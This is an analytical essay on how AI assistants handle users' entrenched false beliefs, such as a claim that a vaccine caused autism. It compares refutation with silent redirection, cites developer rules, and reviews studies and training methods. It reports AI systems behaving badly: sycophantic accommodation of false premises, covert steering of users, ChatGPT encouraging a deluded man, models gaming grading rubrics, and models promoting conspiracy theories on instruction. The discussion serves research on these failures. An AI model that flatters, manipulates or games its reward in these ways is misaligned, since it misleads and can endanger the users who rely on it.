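OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, covers the first impression in its rule against "lying by omission", which it defines as deliberately withholding information "that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". This definition makes the first premise unnecessary, because the omission counts as a lie even if the user infers nothing from it. Many people would find "lying" too strong a word for failing to correct a belief the user already had. The argument is more convincing when the silence also suggests agreement.

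### What users infer from silence

An obvious reply is that silence isn't assertion. A librarian who fetches a book on astrology hasn't endorsed astrology. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document for its Claude models, has a similar example. If a user asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain the card without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. Anthropic doesn't consider this deceptive, because it's clear from context that Claude is answering within the practice of tarot, and the user can still ask what Claude thinks of it.

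The letter doesn't meet the first of these conditions. Someone who asks about a tarot card knows that the answer describes a practice. The user with the letter has stated a medical cause as fact and receives medical information, with no sign that the assistant is setting the claim aside. The user could ask what the assistant thinks, but people who are certain seldom see a reason to ask. Anthropic also advises care where an answer within such a framework could do harm, as with alternative medicine, though it bases this advice mainly on avoiding harm rather than on honesty.

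How much a user can infer from an assistant's silence depends on how often it disputes false claims. Suppose an assistant never disputes true claims and disputes 90 percent of false ones, so it is ten times as likely to stay silent about a true claim as about a false one. If a user is 90 percent sure of a claim, the odds are 9 to 1, and silence should multiply them by ten, to 90 to 1, or about 99 percent. If the assistant disputed only 10 percent of false claims, silence should raise the odds only to 10 to 1, or about 91 percent. Silent redirection is therefore more misleading from an assistant that usually corrects mistakes than from one that rarely does.

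Real users don't calculate like this, and in the third experiment on genetically modified food, the bypassing article didn't noticeably strengthen belief in the tumour claim. However, the article wasn't a reply to anything the participants had written, so they had no reason to think its writer had considered their belief and accepted it, whereas the user with the letter does have a reason to think this.

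### Whether the assistant knows, and whether it matters

The second premise is secure for the general claim that vaccines cause autism, but an assistant knows much less about the boy. It can't check when he stopped using words or what else was happening at the time. Sambara and colleagues acknowledge that doubting patients' reports can undermine their trust and autonomy, and that physicians also make mistakes. The assistant can dispute that a vaccine caused the change in the boy without questioning what the user saw.

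Another objection is that the user did not ask about the claim. If they had mentioned the vaccine while asking for help with the nephew's birthday card, a correction would have been irrelevant. In the letter, though, the false claim is the reason for the refusal. A reasonable test is whether the user might want different help if they knew the claim was false.

OpenAI's document includes a comparable case. A user who is fed up with work asks for a resignation letter to hand in the next day, having earlier told the assistant that a stable income and saving for a home were priorities. In the recommended reply, the assistant brings up the savings goal before drafting anything. OpenAI wants the assistant to respect the user's decision once the user understands such a concern. The comparison is imperfect because a resignation mainly affects the person who resigns, while the daughter would bear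 the risk of the vaccine letter.

Anthropic's honesty rules wouldn't determine whether Claude should draft the letter either. They apply to sincere assertions, in which Claude puts forward a claim as true, and not to performative ones, such as a persuasive essay that Claude and the user both know doesn't express Claude's own view. A letter in the user's name is closer to the essay, so whether Claude should write it depends on the possible harm. The honesty rules still apply to what Claude tells the user alongside the draft.

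Assistants can also correct people when they should be listening. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tested ten open-weight (downloadable) models with prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, because the question is about what the user believes. Across 500 true and 500 false statements, the models answered correctly 28 percentage points less often when X was false. When the prompt began "I vaguely remember" instead, the gap was 50 points.

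The models seem to have answered "Is X true?" instead. In a sample of their written reasoning, 43 percent mainly checked the facts. When the statement was false, models that reasoned this way were right 25 percent of the time, and the rest 76 percent. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false statements from 48 to 81 percent for wordings such as "I believe" and "I think". Most of the failure therefore came from confusion about the task rather than inability.

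This confusion would matter if the user asked an assistant to summarise their worries for the daughter's doctor. The summary should record that the user believes the vaccine caused the autism, because the doctor needs to know. But Nguyen and Salim warn that the instruction they tested as a remedy could also suppress legitimate corrections. An assistant that distinguishes what the user believes from what is true can write an accurate summary and tell the user separately that the belief is false.

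Timing is a better reason for silence. Someone who has just heard of a child's diagnosis may be too upset to take in an explanation of what didn't cause it. Anthropic lets Claude be judicious about when and how to share things, as long as it stays honest. Waiting is easy to defend if the correction comes before the user acts on the belief. But a doctor can return to the subject at the next appointment, while an assistant may never hear from the user again. If the user plans to send a letter based on the belief tonight, the assistant can express sympathy first, but it should correct the belief in the same reply.

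### Steering people without telling them

Redirection also faces the opposite complaint, that it influences people too much. An assistant that doesn't address the autism claim chooses facts about measles because they are likely to make the user favour the vaccine, without telling the user that this is why. On one common view, influence is manipulative when it bypasses a person's judgement instead of engaging it.

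Facts about measles seem acceptable by that standard. They are true and relevant, the user can weigh them like any other reason, and no reply can mention everything. They engage the user's judgement if the user compares the protection from measles with the feared harm. But bypassing may also work by taking the user's mind off the harm, and a user who noticed this might object and want to return to the nephew.

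One test is whether the assistant could reveal its aim without losing the effect. It might write, "I'm telling you about measles because I think your daughter should have this vaccine." If the facts still persuaded the user, the influence didn't depend on secrecy. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference to the result, but that AI was refuting a conspiracy theory, and nobody seems to have run the same test on bypassing.

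OpenAI's rules forbid an assistant from steering users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", for example by selectively emphasizing or concealing relevant facts. In one illustration, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. The unacceptable answer describes the square's cultural importance and the founding of the People's Republic there, but leaves out the killing of protesters in 1989. Every sentence in such an answer could be true. If the user with the letter asked outright whether MMR causes autism and the assistant talked only about measles, it would be evading the question in the same way.

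A defender of bypassing could reply that it serves the user's own goal of keeping the daughter safe. That is a fair point, and many good doctors would reason the same way. But anybody who feels sure of what another person really wants can use this argument to justify steering them. Anthropic is also cautious because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It therefore prefers replies that help people weigh evidence for themselves, though it adds that Claude can still say that some things are false.

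Refutation usually leaves the user freer to disagree than redirection does. Someone who reads "the vaccine didn't cause it, and here is why" knows the assistant's position and can question the studies or reject the conclusion. But an assistant can contradict people openly and still hide how it is trying to persuade them. The AI in Hopkins and colleagues' values dialogue, for example, had instructions not to make it obvious that it had seen a summary of the participant's values. Persisting in the argument can also be disrespectful. OpenAI permits persuasion when a user asks for it, as in "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", but otherwise wants the assistant to point out a factual error without pressing the user to agree.

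The assistant could meet both complaints by writing, "I don't think the vaccine caused his autism, and I can explain why if you'd like. I'd also like to tell you how well it would protect your daughter, because I think she should have it." The user then knows what the assistant believes and what it hopes to achieve, and can choose which subject to discuss. This is no longer redirection, but the change adds only one sentence, and the evidence on backfire gives little reason to omit it.

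### Contradiction and gentleness in developers' rules

Both companies want their assistants to correct people kindly, but they don't ask for contradiction in every case.

| Situation | Recommended response | What the rule asks for |
|---|---|---|
| A user takes it for granted that the Earth is flat (OpenAI) | Give the scientific consensus and ask why the user brought it up | Both contradiction and gentleness |
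| The user insists that the Earth is flat (OpenAI) | Repeat that the consensus differs, then stop | Both, without further argument |
| A user thinks newscasters can read their thoughts (OpenAI) | Suggest coincidence and ask about times when it didn't happen | Gentleness, with indirect doubt |
| The same user is distressed and asks why the newscasters are targeting them (OpenAI) | Offer sympathy, mention stress as a possible cause and suggest talking to a clinician | Gentleness, with indirect doubt |
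| The truth is unwelcome or controversial (Anthropic) | Give an honest assessment with compassion and context | Both |
| A user asks what a tarot card means (Anthropic) | Explain the card | No contradiction unless the user asks |

OpenAI's bad and recommended answers about the flat Earth both contradict the claim. In the bad one, the assistant apologises that it "cannot agree with or endorse" the claim and calls it a misconception. The problem is the lecturing tone, because the recommended answer also makes clear that the Earth is roughly a sphere. If the user then describes how flat the horizon looks, the assistant explains why it looks that way and how ships disappear over it hull first. The assistant thus refutes the claim with an alternative explanation once the user has shown some interest.

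Anthropic warns against the opposite fault, epistemic cowardice, which it describes as giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or to placate someone. An assistant that answered the letter with "there are many views on vaccines" would be doing this. Arguably, so would one that discussed only measles to avoid an argument about autism.

For delusions, OpenAI wants the assistant to affirm what the user feels "without affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief". The assistant doesn't plainly say that newscasters can't read minds in either of the recommended replies about them. The first reply resembles guided discovery in cognitive therapy, but it begins with the assistant telling the user that they seem to have "noticed a strong link" between their thoughts and the broadcasts, which a person with this delusion could easily hear as confirmation. "I can see why that would feel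 strange" would be safer.

OpenAI considers that same reply inadequate for the distressed user because it doesn't address the distress. The assistant should then stop examining the belief and help the user get support. This partly supports the argument from timing, but OpenAI's guidance on mental health also rules out changing the subject. One of its examples of a bad answer to someone thinking of suicide is a suggestion to talk about something else.

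These rules also differ in how easily others can override them. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the rule on delusions. Users, and developers who build products on the model, can override the rule against lying, including lying by omission, with explicit instructions, and context alone can override the advice to correct errors gently. A company could therefore tell its chatbot not to correct customers' mistakes, and the customers might not know, although OpenAI notes that misleading people may break its usage policies. Anthropic lets businesses instruct Claude to decline certain questions, but not to endanger users' health or give them false information that could deceive them.

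(These are OpenAI's rules as of October 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced an update that December with principles for users aged 13 to 17.)

### How assistants handle false assumptions

Sambara and colleagues collected 1,103 health questions that verified clinicians on a Reddit forum had answered by correcting an assumption. For example, someone alarmed that their smart ring recorded a resting heart rate of 20 beats per minute might ask about a chest examination, when the problem is probably the ring. The researchers gave 100 questions to five models, then repeated the test after telling the models which assumptions were false.

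| Model | Addressed a false assumption | Accommodated one | Addressed one when told | Accommodated one when told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 100% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 99% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 95% | 39% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 98% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% | 92% | 49% |

These researchers define redirection as including a correction of the misconception, so a model that silently turned to a more useful topic would fail their first measure. Their results therefore can't show how well silent redirection works.

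The better models failed more often by accommodating a false assumption than by saying nothing about it. GPT-5 addressed a false assumption in 88 of its 100 replies and accommodated one in 73, so at least 61 replies must have done both. Some questions contained several false assumptions, and a reply may have corrected one and accepted another. Telling the models what was false almost eliminated the silence, but they still accommodated between a third and three-fifths of the questions by giving the requested instructions anyway. Sambara and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible, because it tends to equate helpfulness with answering the question as asked.

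A correction can also be too short to notice. Physicians reviewed ten replies in which GPT-5 had addressed a false assumption, and in three the correction took up no more than 5 percent of the text. A patient who asks how to monitor a dangerous diet may read one line of warning and then a page of instructions. The patient will probably infer more from the instructions than from the warning about what the assistant considers acceptable.

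The five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The test also included only questions that a clinician thought needed correcting, so it can't measure how often the models would dispute a sound assumption, and a model that contradicted every patient could get a perfect score for addressing false ones.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a more recent test with NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. The researchers chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"), and put all 30 to six popular chatbots in July 2026. About three-quarters of the answers met the criteria for success, which were opening with a direct correction, assessing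 the claim or its sources accurately, and reaching the right conclusion.

Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, and outlets aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots said the premise was wrong. Meta AI did worse with a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France after medical treatment. It attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but may not help much after several paragraphs repeating the falsehood.

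Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. The first point applies to redirection generally, since true context can help a reader who goes on to check the claim. But a reader who asks why Ukraine bombed the monastery doesn't know there is anything to check. The test also used single questions typed by researchers, so it didn't measure whether the chatbots would have maintained their corrections if a user had argued back.

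### Tests with delusional users

Going along with a false belief is most dangerous when the user is losing touch with reality. *AI Induced Psychosis*, a 2025 comparison of how models respond to users with symptoms of psychosis, recounts a case reported in the press. ChatGPT told a man called Eugene Torres that he would not fall if he jumped from a 19-storey building, as long as he truly believed he could fly.

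According to *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of possible psychosis or mania. This figure includes people who would have been ill anyway, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots cause or worsen delusions. Some documented cases involved people with earlier psychotic or mood disorders, lack of sleep or social isolation, but others involved people with no psychiatric history. The delusion is often about the AI itself. An assistant that has become part of a delusion may have trouble correcting it, because the user may treat whatever the assistant writes as further evidence for it.

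That study, *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026), tests how the earlier part of a conversation affects a model's response to a delusional belief. It examines users who are both deluded and distressed, because earlier work had mostly assessed general therapeutic quality or whether a model could spot a crisis in a single message. Single messages are a poor guide to these cases because an assistant might suggest coincidence when a user first mentions the newscasters, then give in after an evening of being told that it doesn't understand.

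OpenAI's figures have a similar limitation. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) report that GPT-4o followed the company's rules in 72 percent of test cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent, as judged by another OpenAI model. The 596 prompts cover the whole Model Spec, so the overall scores don't measure how often a model leaves a false belief unchallenged. The prompts are also short and mostly describe simple, everyday situations, so a model could do well on them and still agree with a sleepless user's false belief at the end of a very long conversation.

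## How an assistant could be trained to use each approach

OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules for how their models should answer false claims. To make a model follow such rules, developers can put instructions at the start of every conversation, or change the model itself by training it on examples or rewarding some replies over others. Researchers have tried all of these methods on related problems, such as counselling and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). None of these researchers appears to have trained an assistant to choose between refuting an entrenched belief and redirecting attention from it.

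### Choosing an approach and carrying it out

An assistant that answers the user with the letter has to settle on an approach and write a reply that carries it out. If x is the conversation so far, s is the approach and y is the reply, then

p(s, y | x) = p(s | x) × p(y | x, s)

The first factor is the probability that the assistant chooses that approach in that conversation, and the second is the probability that it writes that reply given the approach. Suppose an assistant chooses to refute the autism claim in 80 percent of such conversations, but only 70 percent of its attempts clearly tell the user that the claim is false. The user then gets a clear refutation 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent of the time. Always choosing to refute would raise this to 70 percent, while making every refutation clear would instead raise it to 80 percent.

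The choice could depend on at least four things.

| Consideration | The letter to the clinic | A case that calls for a different reply |
|---|---|---|
| Does the request rely on the false claim? | Yes, the claim is the reason for refusing | The user mentions the vaccine while asking for help with a birthday card |
| How much harm could follow? | The daughter could catch measles | The user thinks goldfish forget everything within seconds |
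| What state is the user in? | Worried, but able to discuss it | The user heard a child's diagnosis an hour ago |
| Is belief or behaviour at stake? | Both | The user has already booked the injection and wants to know how to keep the child calm |

For the letter, these considerations favour a refutation followed by facts about how well the vaccine would protect the daughter.

Doctors weigh similar factors. Sambara and colleagues analysed why clinicians on the Reddit forum corrected patients' assumptions instead of answering their questions as asked. Often the patient had not realised how urgent or dangerous the situation was, or had started from a wrong diagnosis. Some patients wanted a prediction that nobody could make, so the clinicians asked for more information or explained that one person's outcome can't be predicted with certainty from population figures.

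Current models seem to respond to the wrong cues when correcting users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 14 models validated a claim that called for correction or qualification. On average, they did so 34.2 percent of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 percent of the time when the user seemed very open to it. An assistant with this tendency may be least likely to correct the people whose beliefs are most entrenched.

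The models did worse when a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message. The profile raised the rate in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was about the same whether the stakes were medium or high. The users were synthetic, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often this happens in real conversations.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers might leave user profiles out when a question calls for correction. But an assistant needs to know something about a user to judge whether they are too upset for an explanation. The assistant could instead decide whether the claim is false without looking at the profile, then use the profile only for timing and wording, though this approach is untested.

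### Instructions in a prompt

The easiest method is to describe the approach in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. This needs no training data and can have a large effect. In the trial by Ross and colleagues, an AI instructed to correct financial misconceptions greatly weakened them, while one instructed only to discuss them did not.

A single instruction to be accurate can also matter a great deal. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, by Costello and colleagues, reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The AI argued either for or against the theory. When the researchers let GPT-4o lie, its arguments for a theory raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100, and its arguments against one lowered belief by 12.9.

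In the next experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It raised belief by just 4.6 points when promoting a theory, but still lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against one. The two experiments recruited their participants separately, so this isn't a randomised comparison, but the drop in how much GPT-4o raised belief is large. Explicitly false statements fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent of the claims it made in support of the theories. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts.

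GPT-4o could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. An instruction to be accurate therefore wouldn't stop an assistant from discussing only measles with the user. If the developer wants the assistant to tell the user that vaccines don't cause autism, the prompt has to include that instruction.

Longer prompts don't always help. Sambara and colleagues told models to identify any false assumptions before answering a patient. GPT-5 still accommodated false assumptions in 72 percent of replies, down from 73, while Qwen 3 32B's rate fell from 80 to 56 percent. None of the five models became much better at pointing the assumptions out. Supplying relevant medical texts also reduced accommodation, but the models then corrected false assumptions less often. MedGemma's rate fell from 71 to 36 percent.

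A developer can also make the model choose an approach before it replies. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with human therapists, using ten types of "move" such as asking a question, reflecting a feeling or challenging a belief. The models asked far more questions than the therapists did. Listing the moves in the system prompt had little effect, but turning each move into a tool, a function that the model calls before it replies, roughly halved the average difference between the models and the therapists.

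Calling a tool amounts to choosing a strategy, s, before writing the response, y. An assistant could have separate tools for refuting a claim, asking about the user's reasons and offering another fact, although nobody seems to have tested this on false beliefs. Baldo and colleagues measured only how closely the models resembled therapists, not whether clients got better.

Other prompts handle the same problems more simply. The prompt in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a warning that ending every reply with a question can seem mechanical. The system in *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (2025) looks up strategies from similar moments in five counselling dialogues and gives them to the model as examples.

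Prompts are easy to change, but that also means whoever writes the next prompt can undo them. Training can make a behaviour harder to override. In Costello and colleagues' last experiment, the prompt allowed four newer models to invent evidence. When told to promote conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly did so, but GPT-5.2 argued against the theories in 62.5 percent of conversations.

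### Training on labelled replies

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example replies. To teach the approaches this way, a developer needs conversations in which the replies are labelled by approach.

*MIThinker* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build training examples for motivational interviewing. The researchers started with 110 sessions on subjects such as drinking and smoking, in which annotators had labelled the counsellors' replies by strategy. Counsellors rarely explain why they chose a reply, so the researchers had a language model write up to 20 possible lines of reasoning for each one, covering what the client believed, wanted and felt, and why the strategy suited them. They kept the reasoning that helped GPT-4o write a reply closer to the counsellor's real one, which left 31,444 examples.

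They trained a small model to produce this kind of reasoning, then refined it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs. The small model assesses the client and picks a strategy, and a larger model writes the reply. With GPT-4o as the writer, the system offered 1.17 reflections per question, compared with 0.28 for GPT-4o given only a description of the method and 1.28 for human counsellors in high-quality sessions. Most of the improvement came from supervised training, which reached 1.11 without reinforcement learning.

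So a small model can learn to choose a strategy for a larger one to carry out. It is less clear whether this helps people, because GPT-4o also played the clients. The reasoning may also be a plausible explanation of what a counsellor said rather than the real one. A model can't learn from sessions about drinking how to tell someone that a vaccine didn't cause autism.

To train an assistant to refute false beliefs, a developer could start with the patient questions and clinicians' answers that Sambara and colleagues collected. The researchers found them by having GPT-5 compare the question each patient asked with the question the clinician in effect answered. A physician checked 300 of the selected cases and rejected only seven, so the same method might find examples in other fields. All of these questions needed correcting, so the developer would also have to add questions with sound assumptions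 and questions with harmless errors that don't need correcting.

Imitation can also exaggerate habits. *DecoupledESC* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied models that comfort people in distress. Across four random samples of test conversations, a model with supervised training chose to ask a question 512 times, compared with 404 times for human supporters. It offered reassurance 209 times, compared with 327 for the humans. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training a model only on good replies, without showing it what to avoid.

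Giving each reply a single label can be too simple, because a good reply to the letter might acknowledge what the user saw, refute the claim and describe the benefits of the vaccine. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) compares the usual approach of using one strategy per reply with methods that allow several.

### Pairs of replies that differ in one respect

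Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same conversation and trains the model to make the better reply more likely and the worse one less likely. The model therefore gets examples of what to avoid, but the pairs don't identify which of the many differences between the two replies made one better.

If the rejected reply refutes the autism claim coldly, the model may learn to avoid refutation, although the developer meant to discourage coldness. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in their data. Models chose strategies better after training on pairs where the rejected reply had both the wrong strategy and poor wording than on pairs where only the wording was poor. The researchers therefore trained one model to choose the strategy, with 21,370 pairs of strategies, and another to write the reply, with 11,887 pairs of replies. This worked better than training one model to do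 both. However, the preferred replies averaged 125 characters and the rejected ones 84, so the writing model may have partly learned to prefer longer replies.

Character training, which gives an assistant a lasting personality, can have the same flaw. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used about ten first-person statements to describe each of 11 characters. A larger model played the character to produce the preferred replies, and the model in training produced the rejected ones without those instructions, so the replies differed in which model wrote them as well as in character. The researchers then had the trained model describe itself and talk to itself in character, and trained it further on the results. These characters withstood attempts to break them better than characters set by a system prompt.

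One of the 11 characters tells people hard truths, and another gently validates their feelings. A developer could use the method to make an assistant generally candid and kind. But a personality stays much the same across conversations, while the letter and the birthday card require different decisions about whether to correct the user.

To teach that decision, the two replies in a pair should match in everything except the approach. Nobody appears to have built such a set for false beliefs, but a pair for the letter could look like this:

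- **Refuting:** "The vaccine did not cause his autism. Signs of autism often appear around the age when children get this vaccine. Two doses would protect your daughter well against measles."
- **Redirecting:** "You noticed a real change in him. Signs of autism often appear around the age when children get this vaccine. Two doses would protect your daughter well against measles."

Both replies are the same length and contain the same supporting facts. The developer would mark the refuting reply as better here, but for the birthday card would prefer the reply that doesn't discuss the vaccine. Without pairs like the birthday card one, the model would learn to correct everybody.

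The redirecting reply above is a little warmer, because acknowledging what somebody saw is friendlier than telling them they are wrong. It would be hard to remove this difference from every pair, but the developer could add pairs in which the refuting reply is warmer. Length is easier to control. For example, the prompt in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) assigns the model a strategy and limits its reply to 25 words and one question mark.

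### When approval counts for too much

Developers often train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's comparisons of replies, train a reward model to predict which replies people will prefer, and then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. What the assistant learns depends on how much the scores reflect accuracy and how much they reflect whether the reply pleased the user.

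Suppose the reward is a weighted average of the two, where w is the weight on approval:

reward = (1 − w) × accuracy + w × approval

The accuracy and approval scores in this table are invented. Accuracy here covers the impression the whole reply leaves, so the redirecting reply loses points for not addressing the autism claim.

| Reply | Accuracy | Approval | Reward at w = 0.3 | Reward at w = 0.6 | Reward at w = 0.8 |
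|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.58 | **0.74** |
| Redirecting | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.63 | **0.66** | 0.68 |
| Refuting | 0.9 | 0.4 | **0.75** | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Refutation scores highest when w is below 0.5, and redirection scores highest when w is between 0.5 and about 0.71. Accommodation scores higher than redirection when 0.1 + 0.8w > 0.6 + 0.1w, or w > 0.5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.71.

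The result also depends on how the developer measures accuracy. If accuracy means the share of sentences that are true, the redirecting and refuting replies both score 1. Redirection then scores higher overall than refutation at any approval weight w above zero, because users like it better, and it remains the highest-scoring reply until w reaches about 0.82. A developer who checked only individual facts could unintentionally train an assistant to avoid contradicting anyone.

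Costello and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much people prefer agreement. In the first, which had 1,092 participants, people rated how much new information the AI had given them on a scale from 1 to 10. The AI that argued for the conspiracy theory averaged 6.15, and the AI that argued against it averaged 5.14. Participants also rated the AI that argued for the theory as more collaborative, at 0.83 versus 0.41 on a scale from −2 (adversarial) to 2 (collaborative). They thought its arguments were stronger, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them.

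Training an assistant on these ratings would reward it for promoting conspiracy theories. Still, people found the AI that disagreed with them more collaborative than adversarial. On a scale from 0 to 1, the collaboration ratings are 0.71 for the AI that promoted the theories and 0.60 for the AI that disagreed. If these were the approval scores in the table, accommodation would score higher than refutation only if w were above about 0.88. These participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, so people with an entrenched belief may dislike refutation more than they did.

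Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise found only a weak preference for agreement in three collections of human comparisons. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more validating reply 28.4 percent of the time and the less validating one 19.8 percent of the time. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points. Much of the preference concerned claims that deserved agreement. But when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less validating reply. The results can therefore depend heavily on who compares the replies.

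Training can turn a small bias into a large one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an idealised form of RLHF:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how hard training pushes the model towards high rewards. At w = 0.8, the reward for the accommodating reply in the table is 0.24 higher than for the refuting one. If β is 10, a model that was equally likely to write either reply becomes e^2.4 ≈ 11 times as likely to accommodate as to refute.

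The researchers tested how often real reward models have this bias by giving them questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, replies that agreed with the user received a higher average reward than replies that corrected them. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies produced more agreement with the user on those questions and less on the others, as the theory predicts.

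Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose subtracting a penalty whenever a reply agrees with a false claim. In the example, a penalty of 0.24 would restore the even odds between accommodating and refuting. They worked out the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement, but have not yet trained a model with it. The method would also need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a reply only hints at it. The penalty would not apply to the redirecting reply, because that reply doesn't agree with the claim. A developer who wants the assistant to correct the user would also have to penalise replies that don't address the claim.

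### Grading replies against a rubric

A rubric lets the developer write such requirements down. It lists criteria with weights, and another model, the grader, decides which of them a reply meets. The reward is the share of the total weight that the reply earns, either by meeting a desirable criterion or by avoiding an undesirable one. A rubric for the letter might be:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
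| Tells the user that the vaccine did not cause the autism | 4 |
| Explains why the signs appeared when they did | 3 |
| Acknowledges what the user saw | 1 |
| Drafts a letter stating that the vaccine caused the autism | −2 |

A reply that refutes the claim, explains the timing and acknowledges the user's experience earns 10 out of 10. One that acknowledges the experience and then discusses only measles earns 3, including 2 for not drafting the letter. But an assistant could also sympathise, add "vaccines don't cause autism" and then write the letter as the user wanted. That reply earns 5, more than the redirecting reply, even though the letter contains the false claim. The developer could prevent this by increasing the penalty, but only after noticing the problem.

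Models trained with rubrics often learn to exploit them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. When GPT-4o-mini graded the medical answers, three stronger models unanimously rejected a growing share of the credits that the model had newly learned to earn, from 39 percent to 65 percent over training. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

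In about a third of the mistakes, the grader gave credit for something the reply had only implied or left out. This would be a serious problem for a rubric meant to distinguish refutation from redirection. A grader could read "autism is largely genetic" as a denial that the vaccine caused it, while the user reads it as compatible with their belief. In another third, the criterion had several parts and the grader gave credit when the reply met only some of them. Separating the denial from the explanation, as in the rubric above, should help with that.

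A better grader can't make up for an incomplete rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) summarises another result from Mahmoud and colleagues, in which a grader using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. The rubrics gave most of their weight to including particular points, so the model wrote longer replies with more claims, and the replies became less accurate and relevant. The survey also notes that a model can meet a safety criterion by adding a stock disclaimer, much like the one-line correction above the letter.

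The wording of a rubric can favour accommodation even when nobody intends it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

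The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, some with rubrics that emphasised one of 20 values and others with rubrics that favoured its opposite. The first group agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time and the second 36.9 percent. This three-point gap had grown from 0.3 points at the start and was still growing when training ended. The effect is modest, especially since the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. For an assistant that has to correct people kindly, "acknowledges what the user saw" is a safer rubric criterion than "is supportive".

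*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so a model can't rely on one template that satisfies them all. Developers can also have people or other models judge some replies without seeing the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.

### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

Training against sycophancy can go too far and teach a model to stand firm even when a user gives it relevant new information. The assistant should keep its view if the user with the letter answers a correction with "You're wrong, I was there". But if the user adds that the daughter once had a severe allergic reaction to an ingredient in the vaccine, the assistant should change its advice.

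Training a model to defer less to users' false beliefs could also make it less able to revise its answers when it gets new information. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that the internal components that support this deference also help the model revise its answers. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) gives the same warning and argues that training should preserve a model's ability to update.

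Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, dealt with this with separate rewards for resisting social pressure and for responding to evidence. Sycophancy fell in all five models they trained. It also fell by up to 17 points on a test with a form of pressure that was not in the training.

The user's statement "I was there" is harder to classify than a wrong quiz answer, because it is good evidence of when the boy stopped talking but not of why. No one seems to have trained a model yet to make that distinction for a belief someone has held for years.

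## How to tell which approach an assistant used

Developers can train or instruct an assistant to redirect, but somebody still has to check its replies because it may not always do so. A model instructed to redirect may add "although vaccines don't cause autism", which contradicts the user's claim, and one instructed to refute may drop the subject as soon as the user objects. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes argued against conspiracy theories that Costello and colleagues had told it to promote.

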